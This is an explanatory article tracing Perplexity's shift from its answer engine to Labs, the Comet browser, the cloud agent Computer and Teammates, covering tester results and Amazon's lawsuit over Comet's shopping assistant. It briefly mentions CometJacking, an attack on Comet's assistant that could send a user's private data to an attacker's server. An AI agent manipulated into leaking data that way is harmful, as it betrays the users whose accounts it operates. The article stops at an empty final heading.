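# Perplexity Labs and Perplexity's move from answering questions to completing tasks

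## From answer engine to Labs: the launch of May 2025

Perplexity Labs is a mode of Perplexity, an AI search service run by a San Francisco company of the same name. A user types one request, and the software browses the web and runs code for ten minutes or more, then returns a report, a spreadsheet, a dashboard or a simple web app. The company launched Labs on 29 May 2025 for subscribers paying $20 a month.

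Perplexity mostly sold answers until it launched Labs, when it began to sell finished work. It went further in that direction with the web browser Comet and the cloud agent Computer. Labs may have been a smaller step than the launch publicity suggested, since Perplexity had already expanded its answers into long reports and its chief executive had already announced a move beyond answers.

### What Perplexity sold before Labs

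Aravind Srinivas, Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski founded Perplexity in August 2022 and that December released its search engine, which the company calls an "answer engine". It searches the web, has a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) summarize what it finds, and shows a short written answer with links to the sources, whereas a conventional search engine returns a page of links. Srinivas, the chief executive, promised "instant, reliable answers to any question" in a January 2024 blog post that Contrary Research quotes in its profile of the company.

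Perplexity's answers had citations from the start. In an interview at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2025) published in June 2025, Srinivas traced them to his doctoral training at Berkeley. A sentence in an academic paper needs a citation or it reads as opinion, and Perplexity's founders wanted an AI that followed the same rule. So they wrote in the prompt that every sentence of an answer should come from a web source with some "domain authority or trust score".

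Srinivas also said the company relied on other firms' language models because the founders expected models to become commodities, lacked the billions needed to compete in building them, and saw plenty of work to do outside the model. This was a sensible bet for a small company, but it left Perplexity vulnerable. Its AI-written summaries had put pressure on Google to adapt, according to Fortune's *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI*, and Google had its own models. Once the big chatbots could search too, cited answers alone were a weaker reason to pay for Perplexity.

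Perplexity launched Deep Research on 14 February 2025. The tool took a question and, by the company's account, ran dozens of searches and read hundreds of sources over two to four minutes before writing a report, which the user could export as a PDF. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025), anyone could run five queries a day for free, and Pro subscribers got 500. Perplexity reported that the tool scored 21.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. That beat several rival models of the time but fell short of OpenAI's Deep Research, and newer models have since passed both.

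Willison (2025), in *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, counted Perplexity as the third company to ship a product with "Deep Research" in its name, after Google in December 2024 and OpenAI twelve days before Perplexity. He thought all three products did effectively the same thing. In January he had written that he doubted most talk of AI "agents" except in coding and research, which Labs later combined.

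### Agents and deliverables

An agent, in the sense that matters here, is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps with tools such as a browser or code, instead of giving one reply. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, describe the usual working cycle. The system interprets the goal and makes a plan, acts by operating a tool, observes what came back, then confirms or revises the plan and goes round again. A chatbot exchanges information with the user in conversation. An agent also does things somewhere else. (One of the paper's six authors is at Harvard and the other five, two of them co-founders, are at Perplexity.)

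Whether Labs counts as an agent depends on how much the definition emphasizes acting on the environment. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Labs* (2025) reported that Labs "employs AI agents" to structure data, draw charts and build small websites. This is right on a broad definition, because the software decides what to look up and what code to write. Yang and colleagues set a stricter test, emphasizing an agent's ability to modify its environment, for example by sending an email or making a purchase. Their list of agent products includes Comet but not Labs. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) similarly separates tools for perception and reasoning from tools for action. Labs fits mostly in the first category. It reads the web and produces new files, but at launch nobody was advertising it as a way to book a flight or clear an inbox.

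Labs produced deliverables, which are finished items that a user can open, download or share. Entrepreneur India's *Perplexity Rolls Out ‘Labs’ to Help Users Execute Projects End-to-End* (2025) used the word at launch for the reports, spreadsheets, dashboards and web apps. Deliverables differ from answers in their format and in who relies on them. An answer is usually needed only by the person who asked, but a spreadsheet goes to a colleague or into a budget, where people who never saw the original request may use it.

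### The launch

Perplexity announced Labs on a Thursday and opened it to Pro subscribers the same day. MacRumors' *Perplexity Gains Labs for Creating Reports, Spreadsheets, Web Apps and More* (2025) gave the plan's price as $20 a month. The new mode appeared in the selector beside the search box on the web and in the iOS and Android apps, with Mac and Windows versions to follow. The Japanese site applech2 (2025) reported that an update on 5 June, a week after the launch, added Labs to the Mac app.

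Labs had no free allowance, unlike Deep Research, and paying users were limited to 50 queries a month, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity challenges Google and Microsoft with new AI tools for code*. In February Perplexity had offered the same subscribers 500 Deep Research queries a day, about 300 times as many over a month. (Its blog post, excerpted on the site Gilbane, described the allowance as "unlimited".) The Labs limit was probably lower because a job with ten minutes of browsing and coding costs far more to run than a report, though the launch coverage does not give Perplexity's reasons. A subscriber who bought the plan only for Labs and used every query would have paid 40 cents a job.

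At the same time, Perplexity renamed Deep Research "Research". Neowin's *Perplexity Labs allows users to create dashboards and simple web apps* explained the change as a way to avoid confusion, since the older tool now fell between ordinary search and Labs. According to Windows Report's *Perplexity Labs Can Build Dashboards, Apps, and Reports from Text Prompts*, Search was now for fast answers, Research for deep reading, and Labs for "the heavy jobs".

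Labs was in some ways the next step in that progression. Deep Research could already plan its own searches and deliver a long document without supervision. Labs worked for longer and could also write and run code, which let it produce charts, data files and working web pages. *Perplexity's Labs lets users create reports, apps, and dashboards*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, also identified the difference as the extra time and the files and small apps that Labs produced.

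### An answer machine and a team

Perplexity described the change in much grander terms in its launch post, which ITPro's *Sick and tired of spreadsheets?* quotes at some length. The company likened its ordinary search to a "dedicated answer machine" available around the clock, and using Labs to "having a team". It said that millions of people already came to Perplexity to feed their curiosity, and that Labs would let them turn that curiosity "into action". Labs would also turn users' ideas and to-dos into "work that's been done", a phrase ITPro found rather vague.

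The comparison with a team implied that Labs would save the time spent on handovers between people as well as the time spent on the work itself. A marketing plan with figures and charts may need a researcher, an analyst and a designer, and somebody has to coordinate them. Perplexity said Labs could do in ten minutes what had previously taken "days of work, tedious research, and coordination of many different skills". But people on a team also question an odd figure or ask what the client really wants. With Labs, most of that was left to the person who typed the request.

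The claimed time savings had also grown. In February, according to the blog post that Gilbane excerpted, Deep Research was going to save users "hours of time". Fifteen weeks later, the claim for Labs was in days. MacRumors repeated it almost as fact, while ITPro attributed it to the company. Neither they nor Neowin and SiliconANGLE reported a measurement behind it, with a named task, a group of people who had done the same job by hand, and a grading of the two results. A fair test would also have to count the time a user spends checking and repairing the output, which could easily exceed ten minutes for a financial analysis. Deep Research had at least launched with a benchmark score that outsiders could compare with other models' scores. For Labs, the coverage had a gallery of sample projects, such as an interactive map of the Pacific War and a dashboard comparing a traditional stock portfolio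 with an AI-powered one. Because the company picked these samples, they show what Labs can produce when it works well but are weak evidence about the typical job.

Although Labs was built to complete tasks, Perplexity still promoted it on the quality of its answers. "Most importantly," the launch post said, the magic behind Labs was "accurate answers that help you make better decisions". The emphasis is reasonable, because a dashboard built on wrong numbers is worse than no dashboard. But accurate answers don't guarantee an accurate deliverable. A reader who doubts a sentence in a cited paragraph can click the link beside it. A spreadsheet can draw on sound sources and still contain an error in a formula, or in the code that cleaned the data, which citations won't reveal. When the Stanford interviewer read out a question she had typed into Perplexity, "Is Perplexity ever wrong?", Srinivas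 cut in with "More than you think." He was joking in front of an audience and gave no error rate, but the remark fits awkwardly with the launch post's emphasis on accuracy.

Srinivas had earlier dated the change to 23 January 2025, four months before Labs, when Perplexity released an assistant for Android phones. He wrote on X that it marked "the transition for Perplexity from an answer engine to a natively integrated assistant". The full post, reproduced in PYMNTS's *Perplexity Adds AI Assistant That Calls Other Apps and Performs Tasks*, also said that the assistant could call other apps and perform "basic tasks". These included reserving restaurant tables through OpenTable, calling an Uber and setting reminders. The Decoder's *Perplexity announces new assistant for Android smartphones* noted that the company had shared no specifics about how reliably these features worked.

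By that account, the company had left the answer engine behind before Labs existed. In the Stanford interview, Srinivas barely separated answers from tasks. He hoped Perplexity would become a "reliable answer machine" that also "helps you accomplish tasks", such as buying things, booking flights and finding deals. The launch post described Labs as a step beyond the answer machine, whereas Srinivas used that term for the whole ambition, tasks included. His version seems to fit the products better. Perplexity was extending its search service in two directions, towards errands in other companies' apps and towards longer pieces of work, and Labs belongs to the second. Users did gain something new in getting a working dashboard instead of a paragraph, but Labs was one step in a change of strategy that had begun by January.

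### How outsiders read the move

Most of the launch coverage agreed that Labs was a major change. McKay, in *Perplexity Launches New Labs Feature*, called it Perplexity's biggest update yet and observed that it had nothing to do with better search results. Commentators disagreed about whether the company was acting from strength or weakness.

The Decoder's *Perplexity's new Labs feature signals its shift toward being more like ChatGPT* argued that Labs brought Perplexity closer to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which had "taken over much of its former lead in AI search". The article gives no usage figures for the lost lead, but the order of events supports the claim. Perplexity had released Deep Research after Google and OpenAI released theirs, and by May 2025 the chatbots could search the web too, which gave Perplexity good reason to look for something else to sell.

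EMARKETER, a market research firm, saw Labs as an attempt to compete with Google and Microsoft in workplace software. It thought Perplexity's advantage was combining search, data structuring and file creation in one place, so that a small team without technical staff could avoid switching between tools. But it said that Perplexity "must prove reliability" against established rivals, that the cap of 50 queries a month would put off larger firms, and that Labs did not connect to the business software those firms already used. It doubted that Labs could meet the demands of large-scale enterprise use.

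The Decoder's reading holds up better than EMARKETER's for Labs as it stood at launch. EMARKETER described a suite of enterprise tools, but Perplexity had released a $20 feature for individual subscribers. The shortcomings EMARKETER itself listed are a fair account of why Labs was not yet much of a threat to Microsoft. Labs also had competition. ITPro pointed out that Microsoft's Copilot could already automate tasks in Excel, that Google's Gemini did similar things in Sheets, and that the startup Sourcetable had raised $4.3 million earlier in the year for a "self-driving" spreadsheet.

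Newer companies were competing for the same work. On 29 May, the day Labs launched, Butterfly Effect, the Chinese startup behind the AI agent Manus, released Manus Slides, according to Tech Now's *Manus Slides Review 2025* (2025). It turned text, documents or links into a presentation within minutes, competing directly with Labs' ability to make slideshows.

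## How a Labs job runs and what early testers found

A Labs job began in Perplexity's usual search box. The user picked Labs from the mode selector, typed a request and attached a file if needed. In *I Tried Perplexity Labs and Here's What I Found*, Sharma (2025) collected several requests that people had shared online in Labs' first days. One was for charts and an interactive dashboard to explain a business's finances, with a CSV file (a table saved as plain text) attached. This job is a useful example because it uses most of what Labs could do.

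### From request to working page

Labs first divided the request into tasks. For the finance dashboard, these might include reading the file, adding up sales and costs for each month, looking up figures for similar businesses, drawing charts and building a page to hold them. If the job needed outside information, Labs searched the web and opened pages, much as Research mode did. Users could also point it to academic papers, social media or financial data, according to No Code MBA's *Perplexity Labs Review 2026* (2026), a hands-on review on a site that sells courses in building apps without programming.

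Labs then wrote and ran code, which Neowin said was for tasks such as structuring data, applying formulas and creating charts, documents and spreadsheets. Code helps because a language model on its own does arithmetic by predicting likely text, and it can make mistakes on a long column of figures. A correctly written program adds the column correctly every time. In the finance job, one short script would read the CSV file, group the rows by month, subtract costs from sales and save the results as a new table. Another would turn that table into a chart.

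A spreadsheet job could stop there, but a dashboard also needed a web page, which Labs assembled from HTML, CSS and JavaScript. HTML sets out the headings, tables and buttons, and CSS controls the layout and colours. JavaScript runs in the user's browser and makes the page respond to clicks, so that clicking on March, for example, redraws the chart for March. If the JavaScript behind a button is missing or broken, the button looks normal but does nothing. Sometimes every button works, but the page displays wrong numbers from an earlier script.

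The launch coverage described these tools but did not name the language models that operated them. TestingCatalog (2025), a site that tracks new AI features, reported that early testers on community forums guessed from the quality of the results that Labs relied on a model in the class of Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had released a week earlier. The coverage also did not specify whether one model or several did the work, or whether anything checked the finished files before the user saw them. Without those details, an outsider looking at a bad dashboard can't easily tell whether the model, the search or the code was at fault.

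### What a user could check

Labs sorted its work into four panes, each useful for a different kind of checking. The Tasks pane showed the steps, so a user could see whether Labs had understood the request or skipped part of it. Sources listed the web pages behind the research. Assets held the files made along the way, all downloadable, which SiliconANGLE listed as images, charts, CSV files and code. App displayed the finished dashboard, slideshow or website, where the user could try the buttons.

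Checking a particular number took more effort. A dashboard's source list shows which pages Labs opened, but not necessarily which one supplied a given figure. The surest way to find out was to open the script in Assets and trace the figure to its origin. Access to the code is an advantage over tools that hide it, but only for people who can read code, and Labs appealed mainly to people who preferred not to write it.

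Users could pause or cancel a running job with a button or the Escape key, and Sharma wrote that they could also edit steps, skip tasks or add instructions. Dataconomy (2025), which called Labs "an extra pair of hands", said this set it apart from a chatbot that makes the user wait for a single response. Correcting a mistake early, such as an analysis of the wrong year, is better than discovering it at the end, but it requires someone to watch the job, and much of the attraction of Labs was that it could work unattended.

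### Fifty runs a month

Sharma noted that follow-up requests in an existing Labs thread counted towards the 50 queries a month. A subscriber who used all 50 paid 40 cents a query, but a finished job cost more if it needed corrections. With one correction per job, the quota covered 25 jobs at 80 cents each, and with three it covered 12 at about $1.60 each. A subscriber who ran only ten queries in a month paid $2 for each query.

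The cap and the waiting probably held people back more than the price, since even $2 is trivial next to the cost of an hour of an analyst's time. Moving a chart's legend used as much of the quota as requesting a new report, and four ten-minute runs take 40 minutes, not counting the time to check the result.

Tracking the quota later became a problem too. desm (2026) complained in a Change.org petition update, *No quota indicators in Web, Windows app, or Comet*, that Perplexity's website, Windows app and browser did not show how many runs remained. Some users had found the count only in the Android app, or by visiting an internal web address that returned it as raw data. By then Perplexity had renamed the mode "Create Files and Apps", although the raw data still had a field called "remaining_labs". This is one dissatisfied customer's account, but it is specific enough that any subscriber could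 have checked it.

### Five projects at DataCamp

Bex Tuychiev ran the most detailed early test in June 2025 for DataCamp, an online training company. Tuychiev gave Labs five projects, which took 10 to 30 minutes each, so the ten minutes in Perplexity's publicity was closer to a minimum than a typical time.

The climate map worked but was basic. An event calendar also worked until Tuychiev asked Labs to add events for 2026, and it returned a calendar with only two events. Labs had probably rebuilt the list instead of adding to it. This failure is annoying under a quota because the user uses a second run to get a worse version and may need a third to recover the original events.

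The football dashboard had wrong details about contracts and injuries. These details are hard to get right because they can change from week to week and outdated articles stay online for years. But they are also the kind of information people would want from a dashboard, and a reader who didn't follow the sport closely would have no reason to doubt what it showed.

A startup tracker had more obvious faults. Its charts were unreadable, its export buttons did nothing, and Labs had used 2024 as the current year. The date error may have come from the underlying model, since language models learn from text collected up to a cutoff date and can produce work that is out of date unless they are given the current date. In a tracker of new companies, an error of one year affects nearly everything, starting with the searches.

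The last project, a dashboard about armed conflicts, failed on the first attempt but worked when Tuychiev ran the same prompt again. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, and a job with dozens of searches and several scripts has many places where two runs can diverge. Labs may therefore succeed at a job it has failed before, and one success doesn't prove that it's reliable. The other four projects might also have gone better or worse on another run.

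Still, the test was more informative than the launch coverage, because Tuychiev used the results and asked for changes. Two of the five projects produced something usable with no known serious fault, one of them on the second attempt. The calendar would have been a third if Tuychiev had stopped at the first version.

### The portfolio dashboard

There was a subtler problem with one of the showpieces in Perplexity's own gallery, the dashboard comparing five years of a traditional stock portfolio with an AI-powered one. According to the DataCamp review, the project's files included scripts that generated synthetic data, meaning numbers that a program makes up according to a rule rather than collects from the world.

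The usual method is simple. A script gives a portfolio a starting value, then multiplies it each month by one plus a randomly drawn return. The programmer chooses the average return and how widely the draws should scatter around it. Suppose that a script uses an average of 1% a month for one portfolio and 0.7% for the other. Leaving out the random scatter, $10,000 grows over 60 months to about $18,200 in the first and $15,200 in the second. On a chart, this looks like evidence that the first strategy is better, but the programmer decided the winner by choosing the two averages. (The figures here are only an illustration. The point holds for any averages.)

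There are good reasons to use synthetic data. Designers often fill unfinished pages with placeholder numbers, and an imaginary AI-run fund has no five-year record to download. But a line chart of invented returns looks the same as one of real returns, and may even look better because invented data has no gaps or awkward footnotes.

Some of the numbers in the gallery's dashboard may have been real, with invented ones filling the gaps. To find out, a user would have to open the scripts and see whether each series was downloaded or randomly generated. Perplexity deserves some credit for making the scripts available to reviewers, but a manager who received only a screenshot of the dashboard couldn't check the numbers.

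### Reports and apps

Other testers generally liked Labs' reports more than its apps. No Code MBA's unnamed reviewer asked for an analysis of Shopify's annual financial filing and got a detailed report with custom charts. A dashboard of the US national debt also came out well, with several pages, historical trends and projections. But a QR-code generator that was supposed to track scans "didn't function correctly when tested", even though Labs had searched Reddit to find out what users of such tools wanted. The reviewer recommended specialized app builders such as Lovable instead. (The site earns commission on some of its links, which is a reason to be careful with its recommendations.)

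Thoughts Brewing, a video channel, had a similar experience with the renamed version. It asked for an interactive app for learning Python. Labs consulted 74 sources and produced an app that wouldn't run inside Perplexity but did run once the presenter downloaded it. That is a much milder failure than a broken program, but someone who chose Labs to avoid handling code might well have given up before downloading it. TestingCatalog had better luck with a small game about leaking news of GPT-5 before its release, though a game is an easier test because its content doesn't have to be true. It said it liked these "interactive storytelling experiences" best of everything it had tried.

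*Perplexity版的Manus很好,但是“套壳”应用的机会窗口越来越小了* (2025), by an unnamed blogger, is the most enthusiastic hands-on account of a Labs report. Its title calls Labs a very good version of the Chinese agent Manus. The blogger asked both products for a report on the movement of Apple's supply chain. Labs finished within minutes and supplied its Python code along with the charts. Manus was still working after 20 minutes and needed help getting into the Reuters website, but the attempt failed anyway. It eventually delivered a five-page PDF whose charts seemed to come from an image generator rather than calculations. The blogger scored the Labs report at 70 to 75, or 85 allowing for its speed, but complained that the charts vanished when Labs' output was moved to a shareable Perplexity page. The blogger also conceded that Manus might do better on other tasks.

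Those scores explicitly excluded factual and numerical accuracy, which the blogger said readers would have to check item by item. That is a large omission when grading a research report, and it suggests another possible reason why reports did better than apps. Anyone who clicks a dead button will notice it, but a wrong figure in a report goes unnoticed until somebody looks it up, and most reviewers don't describe looking anything up. Labs may really have been better at reports, since they have fewer interacting parts, but the reviews aren't enough to tell whether it was or whether the mistakes in reports were just harder to notice.

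Despite the title of Sharma's article, Sharma had no Pro subscription and was judging results that other people had shared. One was a list of at least 15 young American companies that might buy AI consulting, with contact details, and another was a ranking of ten properties near New York for under $1 million. Sharma praised both for following the prompt closely, but doesn't mention contacting a company or checking that a house was for sale. Following the prompt is the easiest thing to judge from a finished page, but the list of companies is useful only if the contact details are correct.

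Jeremy Caplan, who directs teaching and learning at the City University of New York's journalism school, was more measured. He wrote in Fast Company Middle East's *Perplexity’s new AI features are a game changer* that Labs' results "vary widely in my testing", though he listed Labs among the best things about Perplexity and used the company's search as a primary tool. He gave no failure rate, but his remark fits Tuychiev's mixed results.

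### A product that kept changing

The early evidence comes from a handful of people who each tried a few projects, without a common set of tasks or an agreed way of scoring them. Kyle Wiggers, in the TechCrunch launch report *Perplexity’s new tool can generate spreadsheets, dashboards, and more*, expected that Labs probably "doesn't always hit the mark" and held off judging it until testing was possible. Many others wrote about Labs without testing it. The University of Nicosia's *An Introduction to Perplexity Labs* (2025), for instance, explained the features and the quota but reported no trial. A librarian or lecturer deciding whether to recommend Labs to students had little evidence beyond Tuychiev's five projects and Caplan's one sentence.

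The evidence also became outdated quickly. The Chinese blogger noticed improvements within weeks of the launch, so the faults Tuychiev found in June 2025 may have been fixed by the end of the summer. No Code MBA updated its review in April 2026 but still called Labs Perplexity's "latest feature", which suggests that its tests were much older. Usage limits changed too. Android Authority (2026) reported in May 2026 that Pro subscribers were running into differing limits on advanced AI models, so the original 50 queries were a poor guide to what a subscriber could expect a year later.

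AI Agent Store's *Agentic AI Comparison* (2026), a vendor directory, reports that by October 2026 the old web address for Labs led to Computer, Perplexity's newer cloud agent. It also warns readers not to rely on the old Labs allowances. Anyone who entered Tuychiev's five prompts there would now be testing Computer instead of Labs.

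## From Labs to Comet, Computer and Teammates

Labs read web pages and made new files. Six weeks after launching it, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that could also act on other companies' websites. The assistant can summarize an article, send an email or buy something.

After buying the browser company Sidekick, Perplexity developed its own browser, Comet, using Chromium, the open-source software underneath Google Chrome. It released Comet for Windows and Mac on 9 July 2025, but only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It made the browser free in October, then released an Android version in November and an iPhone version in March 2026.

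### How Comet's assistant shops

Federal appeals judge Milan Smith (2026) gives one of the clearest descriptions of the assistant in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. If a user asks for a phone charger from Amazon, for example, Comet loads Amazon's page on the user's own machine, as any browser would. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The assistant follows these instructions in the browser, where the user may already be logged in with an address and a payment card on file.

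A mistake by Comet could be more serious than a bad file from Labs, because Comet could spend the user's money on the wrong charger. The security firm LayerX also described an attack on Comet, which it named CometJacking, that could send a user's private data to an attacker's server. According to LayerX, it reported the problem to Perplexity in August 2025, and Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact. Perplexity later told Time magazine that it had found the issue independently and fixed it.

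### The dispute with Amazon

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Srinivas that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this after the assistant began shopping there. Much of the argument was about the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that identified the assistant. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity also knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

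In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. It also objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. In a public statement, Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps and said shopping agents should likewise work openly and accept a business's decision not to take part. In its later legal complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon added that its conditions of use already required agents to identify themselves.

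Perplexity replied that "user agents are exactly that: agents of the user", according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. On this view, a customer who may shop at Amazon may also send software to do it. The article also pointed out that Amazon had demonstrated its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", in April 2025, so it had a commercial reason to keep a rival out. The label Amazon requested would have let it turn the assistant away, so Perplexity could hardly agree to it without giving up the access it was arguing for.

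Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney, who had indicated it was a close call, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. It never took effect, because the appeals court paused it on the day it was due to start, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and threw it out on 4 August.

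The main question in the appeal was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant shops. Amazon said Perplexity did, because the assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers. It cited a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that kept triggering messages on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Perplexity answered that its servers never entered Amazon's, and compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and card number at checkout.

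The judges sided with Perplexity. They held that the user gains access, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary Comet users criminally liable. They found Amazon's evidence of harm unpersuasive. Only one of the security risks its expert raised involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon.

Smith kept the ruling narrow. It does not cover other kinds of claim against Perplexity, and the result could differ if Perplexity had more control over the assistant than the evidence showed. Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, described the practical effect as a limit on using computer crime laws against agents that run on a shopper's own machine. Where the agent runs could therefore matter for Perplexity's later products, many of which do not run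 on the user's machine.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). As of December 2026, no injunction keeps the assistant out of Amazon's store, but the lawsuit is unresolved. Chesney set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*, 2026).

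### Computer

Perplexity launched Computer on 25 February 2026. Computer is software that runs in the cloud instead of in the user's browser. The company first offered it to subscribers on Max, its most expensive individual plan, and said Pro and business customers would get it within weeks. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter later covered the wider release under the headline *Perplexity Computer hits desktop, mobile, Pro*.

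The user first describes an outcome, such as a website that compares electric cars. Computer breaks this into tasks and subtasks and gives them to sub-agents, which are separate AI workers with one job each. According to Techzine, sub-agents can research the web, draft documents, process data or call on connected online services. They can work at the same time, so one might write the introduction to the car website while another collects prices and ranges. If Computer runs into a problem, it can create more sub-agents to solve it. Finally, it combines their work. Perplexity calls the whole process orchestration.

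Computer also chose an AI model for each part of the job. It had 19 models at launch, and *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026) lists the main ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the coding and orchestration. Google's models did deep research, images and video, xAI's Grok handled small tasks that needed a fast response, and ChatGPT 5.2 did broad searches and recalled details from long texts. In the car example, Gemini might gather the facts, Claude might write the page, and Nano Banana, Google's image model, might draw the illustrations.

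*Perplexity launches 'Computer' super agent* (Jones, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, gave a website, a report and a dataset as examples of what Computer could produce. Labs could already make all three. Computer differed more in how it worked, because it could split a job among parallel workers, use the customer's connected services and keep going for much longer.

It is hard to say how much longer Computer can work than Labs. Perplexity claimed that Computer could run for hours or even months, while the Labs jobs that Tuychiev timed took 10 to 30 minutes. Nobody outside the company could have observed a run of several months by launch day. The claim is also ambiguous, because a job that checks a price every Monday can last for months while doing only a few minutes' work a week. Such a job would be useful, but it is much easier than working continuously on one problem without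 losing track of it.

### The case for orchestration

Srinivas told Goldman that AI models, like the people on a good team, have different strengths. "The orchestration is the product," he said. "The model is a tool." He said more than half of Perplexity's business users already chose several models in one working day. This supports his view that customers see differences between models, though people also switch when the first answer is poor.

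Jones liked the idea of packaging existing technology for people who don't care which software they use. But she saw a big risk for Perplexity if the models became commodities, since a service for switching between them would then be useless.

This objection is awkward for Srinivas because Perplexity's founders had expected models to become commodities. Interchangeable models would keep Perplexity's costs down and make any one supplier easy to replace, but they would also remove much of the reason to pay someone to choose among them. Computer is easiest to sell when the models are similar enough that Perplexity can do without any one of them, but different enough that the choice still matters.

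Jones's conclusion goes a little too far, though. Even if all 19 models were identical, somebody would still have to divide the job, give each one the right files, detect failures and combine the results. Perplexity could charge for that, but its suppliers can do it too. Anthropic and OpenAI already sold coding agents when Computer came out.

Srinivas said he wasn't worried about suppliers cutting Perplexity off. He said Anthropic and Google had sent congratulations on the launch, and that competition among model makers was the strongest it had ever been. The competition is a better reason for confidence, because the congratulations didn't commit either company to keep supplying Perplexity.

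### From the cloud to the user's machine

Srinivas also argued that Computer was safer than OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, because Computer ran in the cloud. People often run OpenClaw on their own machine, such as a Mac mini, where it typically has broad access to files, passwords and settings. Srinivas likened this to malware because the agent could so easily damage data or expose private information. Computer worked in a locked-down environment, and users gave it tasks much as they might message a colleague.

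He also argued that Computer was more convenient. He said OpenClaw had taken Perplexity's own engineers a long time to set up, whereas with Computer "even your mom can text on the app and delegate tasks."

The safety argument is convincing for the user's own machine. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in an isolated environment, the originals on the user's machine survive. But isolation doesn't protect the accounts a user connects. An agent with permission to use someone's mailbox can send an email it shouldn't from the cloud as easily as from a laptop. Working in the cloud also means giving Perplexity the files, which some people and many employers would rather avoid.

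In July 2026 Perplexity announced a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run code and handle files without affecting the user's machine. On 25 August it introduced Portable Computer, which runs on the user's own hardware instead. A "fully local Computer on Mac" followed in November, according to Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026).

Portable Computer conflicts in part with what Srinivas had said six months earlier, in February, when he presented Computer's remote location as part of what made it safe. That argument can't apply to a product on the user's desk. The rest of his position is compatible with Portable Computer if his real objection was to OpenClaw's broad access, since a program can run on a laptop and still be confined to one folder. Local software also addresses the complaint about handing over files. Whether Portable Computer is safer than OpenClaw depends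 on which files and passwords it can reach and what it may do without the user's approval.

Running locally could also weaken the case for orchestration. Claude and Gemini run on their makers' servers, so a version that did all its work on a Mac could not use them. If "fully local" includes the models, users would gain privacy but lose most of the team that Srinivas had described to Goldman.

### Teammates

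On 6 November 2026, Moon (2026) reported in Engadget's *Perplexity's 'teammates' are the company's AI agents for daily work tasks* that Perplexity had launched personal agents that could act as a user's teammates. Perplexity had promised in May 2025 that using Labs would be like "having a team", but Labs stopped when it finished a job. A teammate has a continuing role, such as watching for bug reports or following a market.

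*Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users* (Sugue, 2026) gave the fullest account of how teammates work. Suppose a small software company wants a teammate to handle bug reports. The user connects the messaging service Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub, and approves the permissions the teammate requests. When a customer's complaint appears in Slack, the teammate can plan an investigation and start several agents, each on its own isolated computer, to test possible explanations at the same time. It then collects and checks their results and proposes a code change for the user to review. Afterwards it goes back to monitoring the Slack channel.

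Teammates can ask the user for input, share files and instructions within a project, and message one another when something new comes up. These features provide some of what Labs lacked as a "team". The review step is a sensible safeguard, but it relies on the user having the time and knowledge to judge the work. Someone with five busy teammates could easily start approving work without reading it.

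Few people could try Teammates at first. Sugue described it as a research preview on the web for individual Max subscribers, which excluded Pro users and did not include business plans by default. Max costs $200 a month, ten times the price of the plan that included Labs, according to *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work* (Kanchwala, 2026), which also names OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet as competitors. A week after the launch, Levytam (2026) reported in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates' AI Agents for Ongoing Projects* that an iPhone and iPad version was on the way.

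A new teammate and every agent it starts use Claude Opus 5.5 unless the user chooses other models. Nine months earlier, Perplexity had promoted Computer on its ability to pick the best of 19 models for each part of a job. The change may only mean that one model had become good enough at most office work. But it suggests that dividing up and supervising the work had become more important to Perplexity than switching between models, which fits Srinivas's slogan better than his comparison with a team of varied talents.

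Teammates may also test the limits of the Amazon ruling. Each has its own desktop and browser and can use websites that have no special connection to Perplexity. The appeals judges stressed that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, which is true of Comet because it runs on the user's machine. A teammate's browser presumably runs on a machine provided by Perplexity. If it opened Amazon's store, Amazon would have a stronger argument that Perplexity itself was gaining access, though no court has ruled on that.

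### What became of Labs

No reliable source confirms whether Perplexity merged Labs into Computer, withdrew it or kept it under another name. Perplexity could have renamed the mode "Create Files and Apps" first and merged it into Computer later, when the old Labs address began redirecting there. But neither desm, who reported the new name, nor AI Agent Store, which reported the redirect, gives a date or quotes an announcement.

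Computer may plausibly have absorbed Labs, because it makes the same kinds of reports and websites and Perplexity would have little reason to maintain two tools for the same job. But the redirect isn't enough evidence to call Computer the official replacement for Labs. Companies often redirect an old address to whatever they most want to sell, and the file-making mode may still have been available elsewhere in Perplexity's menus.

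## What studies and reviews say about handing work to Perplexity's agents

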